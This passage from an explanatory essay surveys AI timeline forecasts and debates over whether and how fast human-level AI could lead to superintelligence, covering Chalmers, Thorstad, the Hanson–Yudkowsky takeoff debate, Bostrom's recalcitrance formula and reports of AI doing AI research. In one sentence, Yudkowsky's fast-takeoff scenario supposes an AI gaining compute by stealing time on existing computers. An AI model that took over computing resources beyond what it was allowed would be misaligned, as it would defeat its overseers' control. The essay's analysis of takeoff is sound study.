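The collection has its own bias, because some predictions are more likely to be published than others. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a collector will find only the early dates. The database included Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but left out Mitchell Kapor, who had bet against him that none would.

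To measure this bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who had less reason to say something exciting. In three of seven comparisons, the survey date was later, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts put the effect on the median at less than a decade, which is smaller than the possible effect of who is asked.

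### Four surveys of published researchers

From 2016, AI Impacts surveyed much larger groups, inviting researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they were interested in general AI. Its definition of HLMI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, because unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, not just match them in most professions.

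Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the dates from all four surveys:

| Year of survey | Even odds of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts conducted the last survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about 10 per cent of the recipients replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because AI Impacts took its names from conferences where those companies now publish less.

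*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that these dates depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The mean is 40 per cent and the median is 20 per cent, so the year in which the merged forecast reaches 50 per cent depends on which one the analyst uses. Published figures for the same survey can therefore differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2060 for the 2022 survey, while Portfolio gives 2059.

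The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and the full automation of labour was 69 years in 2023 and still 56 years in the 2024 survey. Respondents in 2024 gave even odds of full automation by 2098, compared with a date of 2042 for HLMI. A reader could reasonably take either year as the researchers' date for human-level AI.

Researchers seem to have done better with nearer events. In 2016 they also gave dates for milestones such as writing a high-school history essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked these some years later and found that they had been too early on six and too late on six. The only result outside their 90 per cent range was for the video game *Angry Birds*, at which AI had not yet beaten people. This good record fits the research on expertise, because people who work on language programs get regular feedback on how fast those programs improve, but it is much weaker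 support for a date 45 years away.

### Later answers on the second step

AI Impacts also asked what would follow HLMI. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI, the same as Müller and Bostrom's overall median. In 2022 the median chance of a similar outcome within thirty years was 60 per cent, between the answers of Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 and AGI groups. The comparison is loose because AI Impacts asked respondents to assume machines that already beat people at every task.

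Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI systems might come to improve themselves repeatedly, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it might happen. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, much as the TOP100 group had been more sceptical than the AGI group. Company researchers may know more about what their systems can do, but they have also chosen to work where people expect rapid progress.

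By October 2026, some researchers thought human-level AI and self-improving AI had already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in which 22 per cent said that artificial general intelligence already existed, 26 per cent said that self-improving AI did, and only 6 per cent said that superintelligence did. The sample is small, and the answers must depend partly on how each person understood the terms. Still, most of those who believed self-improving AI existed evidently did not think it had led to superintelligence yet.

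### What a shift of decades means

Between 2016 and 2024, the researchers' predicted date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier. The old joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away, but in that case the date would have moved eight years later. Still, the 2024 answer of 18 years is within the range where Armstrong and Sotala found many earlier predictions.

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something important, so a shift is not necessarily a fault. Most of the change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and many researchers saw language models do things they had not expected so soon. AI Impacts also drew its 2023 sample from six publication venues instead of two, so the groups surveyed were not quite the same.

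Even if new evidence explains the whole change, a forecast that moves by twelve years after fourteen months of news could not have been accurate to within a few years. More respondents would not have helped. The 2023 survey had 2,778, enough that it mattered little which individuals replied, but they had read the same papers and tried the same products, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

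All three changes so far were towards earlier dates, but this is weak evidence that the next survey will give an earlier date again. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, and the first change was only two years. If researchers had good reason to expect next year's news to move their forecast earlier, they should have moved it already.

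The range of answers has held up better than any single year. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median dates for a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of HLMI were 53 years apart. Someone who planned for that whole range in 2013 would not have been surprised by any of the later surveys, even though AI Impacts used a harder test. Someone who planned only for 2040 would have had to move the date 21 years later in 2016, then reverse almost all of that change by 2024.

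## Why human-level AI might lead to far more capable AI

Müller and Bostrom asked experts how likely superintelligence was to follow human-level AI, but didn't ask why it would. To explain why, the early community relied mostly on Good's argument, which Chalmers restated more carefully. Chalmers's extension premise is that human-level AI will lead to AI+, which is above human level, and his amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++, which is far above it. People could do all the work of getting from human-level AI to AI+, but getting from AI+ to AI++ depends on what the machines can design, so someone can accept one premise and reject the other.

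### Extending a method that works

Chalmers expected that someone would soon improve on the first human-level AI, as happens with other computer products. He called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He argued that if people create human-level AI by an extendible method, they will soon be able to improve the method and get AI+, meaning AI beyond human level. He thought the only open question was whether the first method to succeed will be extendible.

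Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be improved to create greater intelligence. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but, as Chalmers observed, better sex would not make the children geniuses. Whole brain emulation has a similar limit, since making an emulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain. With machine learning, however, engineers can train a larger neural network, give it more data or improve the learning algorithm, all without understanding how the finished network works.

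If emulation came first, Chalmers expected it to help people find an extendible method. Researchers could run emulated scientists on faster hardware, or alter an emulated brain to see which changes help. He also considered enhancing living brains with drugs, surgery or implants, but suspected that the slowness of biological parts would limit the gains.

Experience with machine learning since 2010 mostly supports him. Researchers have measured how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as they increase its size, training data and the computing power they use. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that these "scaling laws" are power laws, in which every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by the same fraction. If that fraction is a tenth, a hundredfold increase cuts the loss by 19 per cent and a thousandfold increase by 27 per cent.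 The method does extend, but each further improvement takes much more computing power, and a lower loss is not the same as more intelligence.

Chalmers's argument also doesn't account for the range of human intelligence. His AI equals an average human, but AI+ must exceed the most intelligent one, and a small improvement to the method might produce a machine only slightly above average. Chess programs, for example, were better than the average player for decades before one beat the world champion. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers wrote that a small amount of extendibility is enough, but that is true only if the range of human intelligence is small too. This problem matters less for his own forecast, because his "soon after" allowed decades, enough time for many improvements.

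Chalmers found a complete rejection of the extension premise implausible. It would mean that people can build a machine as intelligent as a person but never a more intelligent one, and he thought it would be a coincidence if the human ability to create intelligence stopped at exactly the human level.

Stopping near human level would be less of a coincidence for a machine that learns only from human examples. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. But they argue that going beyond existing scientific and social knowledge will probably require experiments, often on people or organisations, which societies will not allow anyone to speed up very much. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting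 group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, quotes them at length.

Ideas in AI research are harder to test than chess moves but easier to test than drugs. A program can test a small change to another program in seconds, but testing an idea on the largest models takes an expensive training run. Neither test needs human volunteers, so AI design is one of the areas where machines have a better chance of learning things that people don't know.

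### A chain of designers

The amplification premise uses the same chain of generations as Chalmers's argument about the self-amplifying capacity G, with intelligence in place of G. Chalmers called the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, human or machine, AI₀. If AI₁ can design a successor that exceeds it by at least the ratio by which AI₁ exceeds AI₀, and every later machine can do the same, the sequence will eventually reach AI++. This is mathematical induction, which shows that something is true at every step by showing that it is true at the first step and that each step makes it true at the next.

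Most of the argument is true by definition. Chalmers defines AI₁ as exceeding its creator, and machines that can build better machines will do so unless something stops them, which he calls a defeater. The one substantial assumption is the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Proportionate gains can lead to superintelligence in far fewer generations than fixed gains. Suppose people score 100 on some scale, and superintelligence requires 10,000. Starting from the human score, machines that gain a fixed 10 points per generation need 990 generations. If each generation instead multiplies the score by 1.1, the hundredfold increase takes 49, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

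Chalmers therefore needed the thesis to hold for only one type of system that people can build. Systems of that type would have to keep producing better ones for perhaps a hundred generations, but not forever.

He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious way for the thesis to fail. In his example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. To find the total, multiply 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and continue. The product never passes 1.214, so a million generations would leave the machines only about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who started the process. Here are that case, the constant one and two in between:

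| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 49 | Highest level possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.59 | 107 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.33 | 1.55 | No limit |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1% (each nine-tenths of the last) | 1.88 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% (each half of the last) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Human level is 1 in this table. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the machines never reach three times human level, although progress might look steady for several generations. If each gain is 10 per cent divided by the generation's number, capability has no limit in theory, but a hundredfold rise takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. An intelligence explosion needs gains that hardly shrink over dozens of generations, and nobody could tell from the first two or three generations whether the gains will last.

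Chalmers thought that gains might even grow, because machines that are 10 per cent better at intellectual work would probably make breakthroughs. He argued that relatively small differences in design ability among people lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance.

A teacher in the audience at a talk Chalmers gave in Berkeley suggested a parody of Good's argument. If people could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects that. Chalmers answered that people may not know how to train the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. Human brains also limit what any pupil can learn.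 AI designers can change the "brain" as well as its education, which removes that last limit. But the parody shows that Good's wording alone does not establish an explosion, since the same wording fits a case where none happens.

An intelligence explosion also requires a machine that can do AI research. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) argued that the machine must understand its own design. An AI built as a general household servant might count as human-level but be useless in an AI laboratory, as many people would be. Loosemore dated the start of the explosion from the day a sufficiently qualified AI "turns up for work" at such a laboratory. Until then, the pace of progress would depend on human researchers.

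### Whether the gains would last

None of the 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper focused on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers was mildly disappointed, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the thesis. Thorstad later examined it in detail and concluded that the evidence for it was far too weak.

He had two complaints about the Turing example. First, it comes from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that gains will continue through many generations of machines. Second, it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer. Turing isn't evidence for the version of Chalmers's argument based on programming ability either, because the computers he designed could not design anything.

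Thorstad then argued that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easier ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took eighteen times as much research as it had at the start. Thorstad added that using machines as researchers would not remove this difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

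This evidence is less damaging than it looks if the product of the research can also do research. Doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million over those 43 years. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, the industry could have run vastly more of them by 2014, easily enough to supply eighteen times the effort. Human researchers don't multiply when chips improve, so the history of Moore's law shows what happens without the feedback that Good described. We can't infer from it how strong that feedback would be, since a million programs might interfere with each other's work or have to wait for the same factory.

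Thorstad's other main argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, roughly 33 million times as many, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling.

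How convincing this is depends on the scale. In chess and Go, players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. Someone could choose either measure. Chalmers had accepted that his argument works only for some measures of intelligence, and Thorstad is right to ask defenders to name one on which both the growth and the proportionality thesis are plausible.

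Thorstad also warned against assuming that fast growth will continue. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites instead shows the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He concludes that the intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not produced the extraordinary evidence it requires. That seems right if the claim is that gains would continue undiminished for a long time. But he accepts that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, so his case is much weaker against AI+ than against AI++. Progress in AI software also had not visibly slowed when Epoch AI estimated that algorithms were becoming about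 200 per cent more efficient each year, although the companies behind it were also spending far more on research.

### Arguments from computing theory

McDermott (2012) claimed to have a mathematical objection. According to the paper's title, there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense "unless *P = NP*".

P is the class of problems that a program can solve reasonably quickly even when they are large, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed answer. One problem in NP is whether a salesman can visit every city on a list and return home within a given distance. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. Eleven cities allow about 1.8 million different round trips, and 21 cities allow about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. If P equalled NP, every problem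 in NP could be solved quickly, but most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ.

McDermott's version of an extendible method required the program at each stage to quickly solve every problem in a certain class, with larger problems at each stage. Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P probably doesn't equal NP but thought this made no difference, because an intelligence explosion doesn't require such a program. A machine needs only to do vastly better than people, who can't solve such problems quickly either. For example, a delivery company doesn't need the best possible route for its vans, and a program that reliably finds very good routes is more useful than a human planner.

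Their reply answers the objection based on the theorem, but hard problems could still cause diminishing returns. Suppose the work needed to find the shortest route through a set of cities doubles with each extra city. A machine with a thousand times the computing power could then handle only about ten more cities in the same time. If improving AI depended on exact solutions to problems like this, each generation would gain less and less from its extra power. Nobody has shown that it does depend on them, and engineers have made most of their progress with methods that find good answers rather than perfect ones.

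In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), McDermott also objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit, as in the bottom row of the table. Chalmers answered that his argument requires every increase to be at least a certain size. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether real increases would be that large. McDermott added that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needed an extendible method only to get from AI to AI+, and that he expected more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods after that.

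Selmer Bringsjord argued that AI could never lead to AI++, because ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class than their own. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class. If so, a machine could be superintelligent and still belong to that class.

### Advantages that need no self-improvement

Muehlhauser and Salamon did not rest their case on the proportionality thesis alone. Their 2012 chapter lists advantages that a machine would have over a person simply because it is software. Some of them would produce superhuman output even if no machine ever designed a better one:

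| Advantage | Why a person lacks it | Superhuman output without a new design? |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable hardware | A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a computer can fill a building | Only if the program can make use of the extra hardware |
| Speed | Signals travel along nerves at 75 metres per second or less, and far faster in electronics | Yes |
| Copying | Training a second expert takes decades | Yes, if the work can be divided |
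| Editing | Surgeons can't rewrite a brain and then undo the change | No, since editing means changing the design |
| Shared goals | Colleagues compete and want different things | Not alone, but it makes copies more useful |

A program exactly as good as one human researcher could get more done in a year, because it can work all 8,760 hours while a person works about 2,000. A thousand copies running at ten times human speed would do about 44,000 years' worth of full-time human work every year. No copy would be more intelligent than the original, so Chalmers would not call any of them AI+, but no human research group could match their output.

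As an example of what extra speed alone might do, Loosemore wrote that an AI scientist working at a thousand times human speed could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a single day. The arithmetic is reasonable. At that speed, a day provides 24,000 hours of thought, or about twelve years of full-time work, and Einstein published his first paper on relativity nine years after leaving school. But the result would also depend on the AI's ability, since most physics students could work for twelve years without discovering relativity.

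Copying has a similar weakness. A thousand copies make the same mistakes, and some work can't be divided. Loosemore's example was that nine women can't have a baby in one month. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of over a billion citations by Johan Chu and James Evans, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers themselves neglected neural networks for decades. A thousand copies of one researcher, all with the same favourite ideas, could make it even harder for new ideas to break through unless someone made the copies differ.

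Even so, Chalmers thought that speed and numbers alone could come close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He suggested that such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. His example requires a speed-up of about 160 million times, on top of the work of hundreds of people, so it goes far beyond the imaginary company above. But the principle doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis, and it also applies at smaller scales. If diminishing returns stopped the machines at 1.2 times human level, people could still face millions of fast, tireless systems, each slightly more capable than a human.

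### How much room there is above people

Greater speed and more copies don't help with a task that people already do as well as possible. For example, a million copies of the best forecaster can't predict a fair coin toss more than half the time. Chalmers saw little reason to think that people were near the limits of intelligence in general, and thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach those limits. McDermott partly agreed, writing that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest level possible.

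Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the question makes sense in that form because, like Pigliucci, they think intelligence is hard to define and measure, especially across species. They would study power instead, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and they think technology has given people a great deal of it.

The AI Futures Project answered with *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a not entirely serious 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Like intelligence, size is hard to define. A very long, thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

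That answers the complaint about definitions but not the point about power, since a brilliant prisoner may have less power than a dull king. An argument that superintelligence would have any particular effect on the world still needs the link Chalmers asked for, between the capacity that grows explosively and the capacities people care about.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks, because in many of the others most of the remaining error comes from chance. For example, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

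The AI Futures Project accepted that some forecasting error is unavoidable but saw no reason why the limit on accuracy should lie at the human level. It compared Narayanan and Kapoor to someone who sees the fastest human run at 25 miles per hour and concludes this must be the speed of light. Forecasting has improved within living memory. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing forecasters in about 1985 and found a small group, later called superforecasters, who beat the previous best. Teams and better software then improved on individual superforecasters. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would probably have placed it, wrongly, at the level of professional pundits.

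Past improvements show that earlier limits were too low, but they don't show how much room for improvement is left. The AI Futures Project conceded that forecasting may not have much. For the second step, though, a limit on predicting elections matters less than a limit on designing AI. An election happens once, and luck can decide a close one, whereas an AI designer can try a thousand changes to a program, measure the results, and keep the ones that work.

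## How fast the second step might go

Even if machines can design better machines, getting from human-level AI to superintelligence could take a weekend or fifty years. Writers on AI risk call this transition the takeoff. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

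Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself until it was far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected improvements to come from many firms and researchers who trade with and copy each other, so that the whole economy would speed up together. They disagreed about how fast the takeoff would go, and disagreed more about how many places it would happen in.

### One team against the world

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool. Some tools help people make other tools, as when engineers use computers to design chips for better computers. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve each other unusually well. It plans to keep its improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in all of history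 that had a large and lasting effect on world growth rates.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team was many years ahead on the most powerful invention of the century, and it used its own tools to improve its tools. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team. He thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

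Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He cared about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better text editor saves a programmer some time but leaves the programmer's brain the same, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the thing that does the designing. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs would build up a bigger advantage than human teams with good tools.

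Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about much of the rest. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when earlier wins make later ones easier, and it shrinks when competitors can copy each other, share standards or need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list. As historical evidence, Hanson said that one form of life seems to have wiped out every rival on Earth, while farming and industry spread far more evenly, mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

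Hanson has been right about copying so far. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI models anyone can download are about four months behind the best private ones. But a four-month lead matters more when progress is faster. If the leader moved ten times as fast and its rivals still needed four months to copy it, the gap would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace.

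Hanson also published a reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, printed directly after their 2012 chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*. It is mostly about values. He argued that whenever change speeds up, older generations have to live alongside younger ones who are more powerful and want different things, whether or not the younger ones are machines. His only point about speed was that past acceleration was "lumpy" and came in a few big transitions, from primates to humans, then to farmers, then to industry. So he did not deny that growth could suddenly change pace.

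His own forecasts were fast by ordinary standards. In 1998 he predicted that machine intelligence would let the world economy double in between a month and a year. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Governments would have little time to react to such growth, even if no single AI got ahead of the rest.

### Chain reactions and recalcitrance

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to restate the dispute as a question about investment. If an AI uses its thinking ability to improve itself, how much more does it gain? He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and explained it using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942.

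In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. In Fermi's pile, *k* reached 1.0006, and the pile's output doubled every two minutes until his team shut it down after 28 minutes.

The reaction grew so slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrive late, from atoms that break down some time after the first split. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which are released at once, *k* was 0.9946. If prompt neutrons alone had given 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this and pulled the control rod out in small steps. Someone who had only watched the output and expected it to keep growing as before could have caused a disaster.

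In one of the three possibilities Yudkowsky described for AI, *k* is well below 1 and improvement fizzles. Suppose an AI's return is the base-10 logarithm of the work it invests. A million units of work return 6. If it then invests 1,000,006 units, it gets back 6.000003, so reinvesting the 6 units adds almost nothing to its return.

With *k* slightly above 1, AI would add to the economy's existing steady exponential growth. A single AI would contribute little compared with seven billion people, and growth would rise smoothly as AI labour got cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

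If *k* is well above 1, the first AI to get good returns improves very quickly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers. It would not have to wait for new chip factories, so its gains would come almost immediately, like prompt neutrons. Yudkowsky favoured this view, and his main evidence was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain does not seem to have become exponentially harder. He added that people had got all the gains from farming, science and computers without being able to redesign their own brains.

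The fossil record is decent evidence against the fizzle, at least for brains up to human size. It is much weaker evidence that one AI would leave the rest of the world behind, because evolution took millions of years and no competitor could copy its designs.

Bostrom offered a simpler way to describe the speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

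A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate rises whenever optimization power grows faster than recalcitrance. An explosion requires the *percentage* growth rate to rise, which happens only if the ratio grows faster than intelligence itself.

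Suppose the AI does all the work on its own improvement, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, and suppose it starts out improving at 10 per cent a year. The growth rate at higher levels then depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance | Growth rate at level 1 | At level 10 | At level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Stays the same | 10% | 10% | 10% |
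| Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

Bostrom gave a reason to expect the pace to change at what he called the crossover, when the system starts to supply most of the effort that goes into improving it. At first, people supply nearly all of that effort, and it grows only as fast as they can hire and fund researchers. After the crossover, every improvement to the system also adds effort. Recalcitrance might also be low at that point if plenty of cheap hardware already exists when someone finds the right software, a situation known as a computing overhang.

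People can use the formula to find out what they disagree about, but not to settle who is right, because nobody had measured recalcitrance and the table's three rows range from stagnation to an explosion.

### Whether weaker systems come first

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a case for a gradual takeoff that became a standard reference in the debate. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. At 3 per cent growth a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double, so a four-year doubling would still be almost six times faster.

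He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so before anyone built a very powerful AI, someone would build a slightly worse one. That AI would affect the world almost as much, and could also improve itself, though more slowly. The very powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world its predecessors had already transformed, and its lead over everyone else would be smaller than Yudkowsky expected.

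Christiano thought this pattern had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. A bomb with slightly too little uranium does not produce a slightly smaller explosion. Anyone who expects a sudden takeoff needs a reason to think AI is more like a bomb than like most other inventions.

The best reason he could find was the difference between chimpanzees and people. Their brains are fairly similar, but only people build cities, so perhaps AI will also be nearly useless until it crosses some threshold. He thought the analogy was weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, while companies try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can. Later evidence has supported him. AI systems were writing a large share of the code at leading companies while still failing at many things a competent researcher can do.

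Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that progress would be gradual, because machines have crossed the range of human ability slowly in areas such as chess. If AI also crosses that range slowly in research, people will have years of experience with mediocre artificial researchers before they meet brilliant ones. But people improved the chess programs, so the programs' slow progress is weaker evidence about a period in which machines do more and more of the improving.

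A gradual takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, compares Davidson's model to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In the model, it takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Clearly superhuman AI follows within another year. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both see this outcome as confirming their views.

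### The part that machines can't do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and machines take over half of the work and finish it instantly. The other half still takes 50 days, so the project goes only twice as fast. In general, if machines do a fraction *f* of the work at no cost in time, total speed rises by:

1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

| Share automated | Days left out of 100 | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1.1 times |
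| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 98% | 2 | 50 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the tasks that aren't automated limit how much research can speed up. This weakens the case for expecting an explosion from AI that can do most research tasks, since automating nine tenths of the work gives only a tenfold speed-up. But progress could still seem to take off suddenly. Going from 98 to 99 per cent automation doubles the speed of research, which is slightly more than the gain from going from 10 to 50 per cent. If companies automated research at a steady rate, most of the acceleration would come at the end.

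Machines also take time to do their share. If they work ten times as fast as people, automating 99 per cent of the work speeds up the project about nine times, rather than the hundred times it would if they worked instantly.

Training time may limit the speedup even if all the human work is automated. Chan and colleagues note that the training run for a leading model can last three months or more. If a company releases a new generation every twelve months and spends three of those months on training, automating everything else makes the cycle at most four times as fast. The company might avoid this limit by improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding ways to train with less computation, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far these approaches can go.

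These workarounds point to the formula's main weakness, which is that it assumes a fixed list of tasks. Yudkowsky had argued that an intelligent system, unlike a heap of uranium, will look for a way around whatever is slowing it down. For instance, if experiments on large models are the bottleneck, AI researchers might learn to predict the results from small ones. Human researchers already do this to some extent. It is unclear how much further this could go or how much it would affect the speed of a takeoff.

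The same arithmetic can produce an acceleration that later stops. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a training process with two necessary parts, where AI is good at improving only one. If each part uses half the computing power, even an infinite improvement in the first only halves the total needed. Progress may be very rapid for a while, which they call a growth spurt, but the spurt ends when the part that AI can't improve uses nearly all the remaining computing power. They expect the biggest gains where it is easy to check whether a change worked, such as in making a finished model run faster. Checking whether a new basic design is better is harder.

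### How much AI research AI was doing in 2026

Most of the evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from the companies that build AI. Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reported that the share of its research and development that its Claude models "lead", meaning that they complete it with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

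OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company did not say what the share was, so it could have risen from 0.1 to 10 per cent, or from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent.

The companies reported these figures themselves, and they benefit from looking advanced, though they also have the best access to the facts. Outside research on earlier systems is a reason for caution, since a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced programmers *less* productive. In May 2026, the evaluation group METR published a survey in which technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

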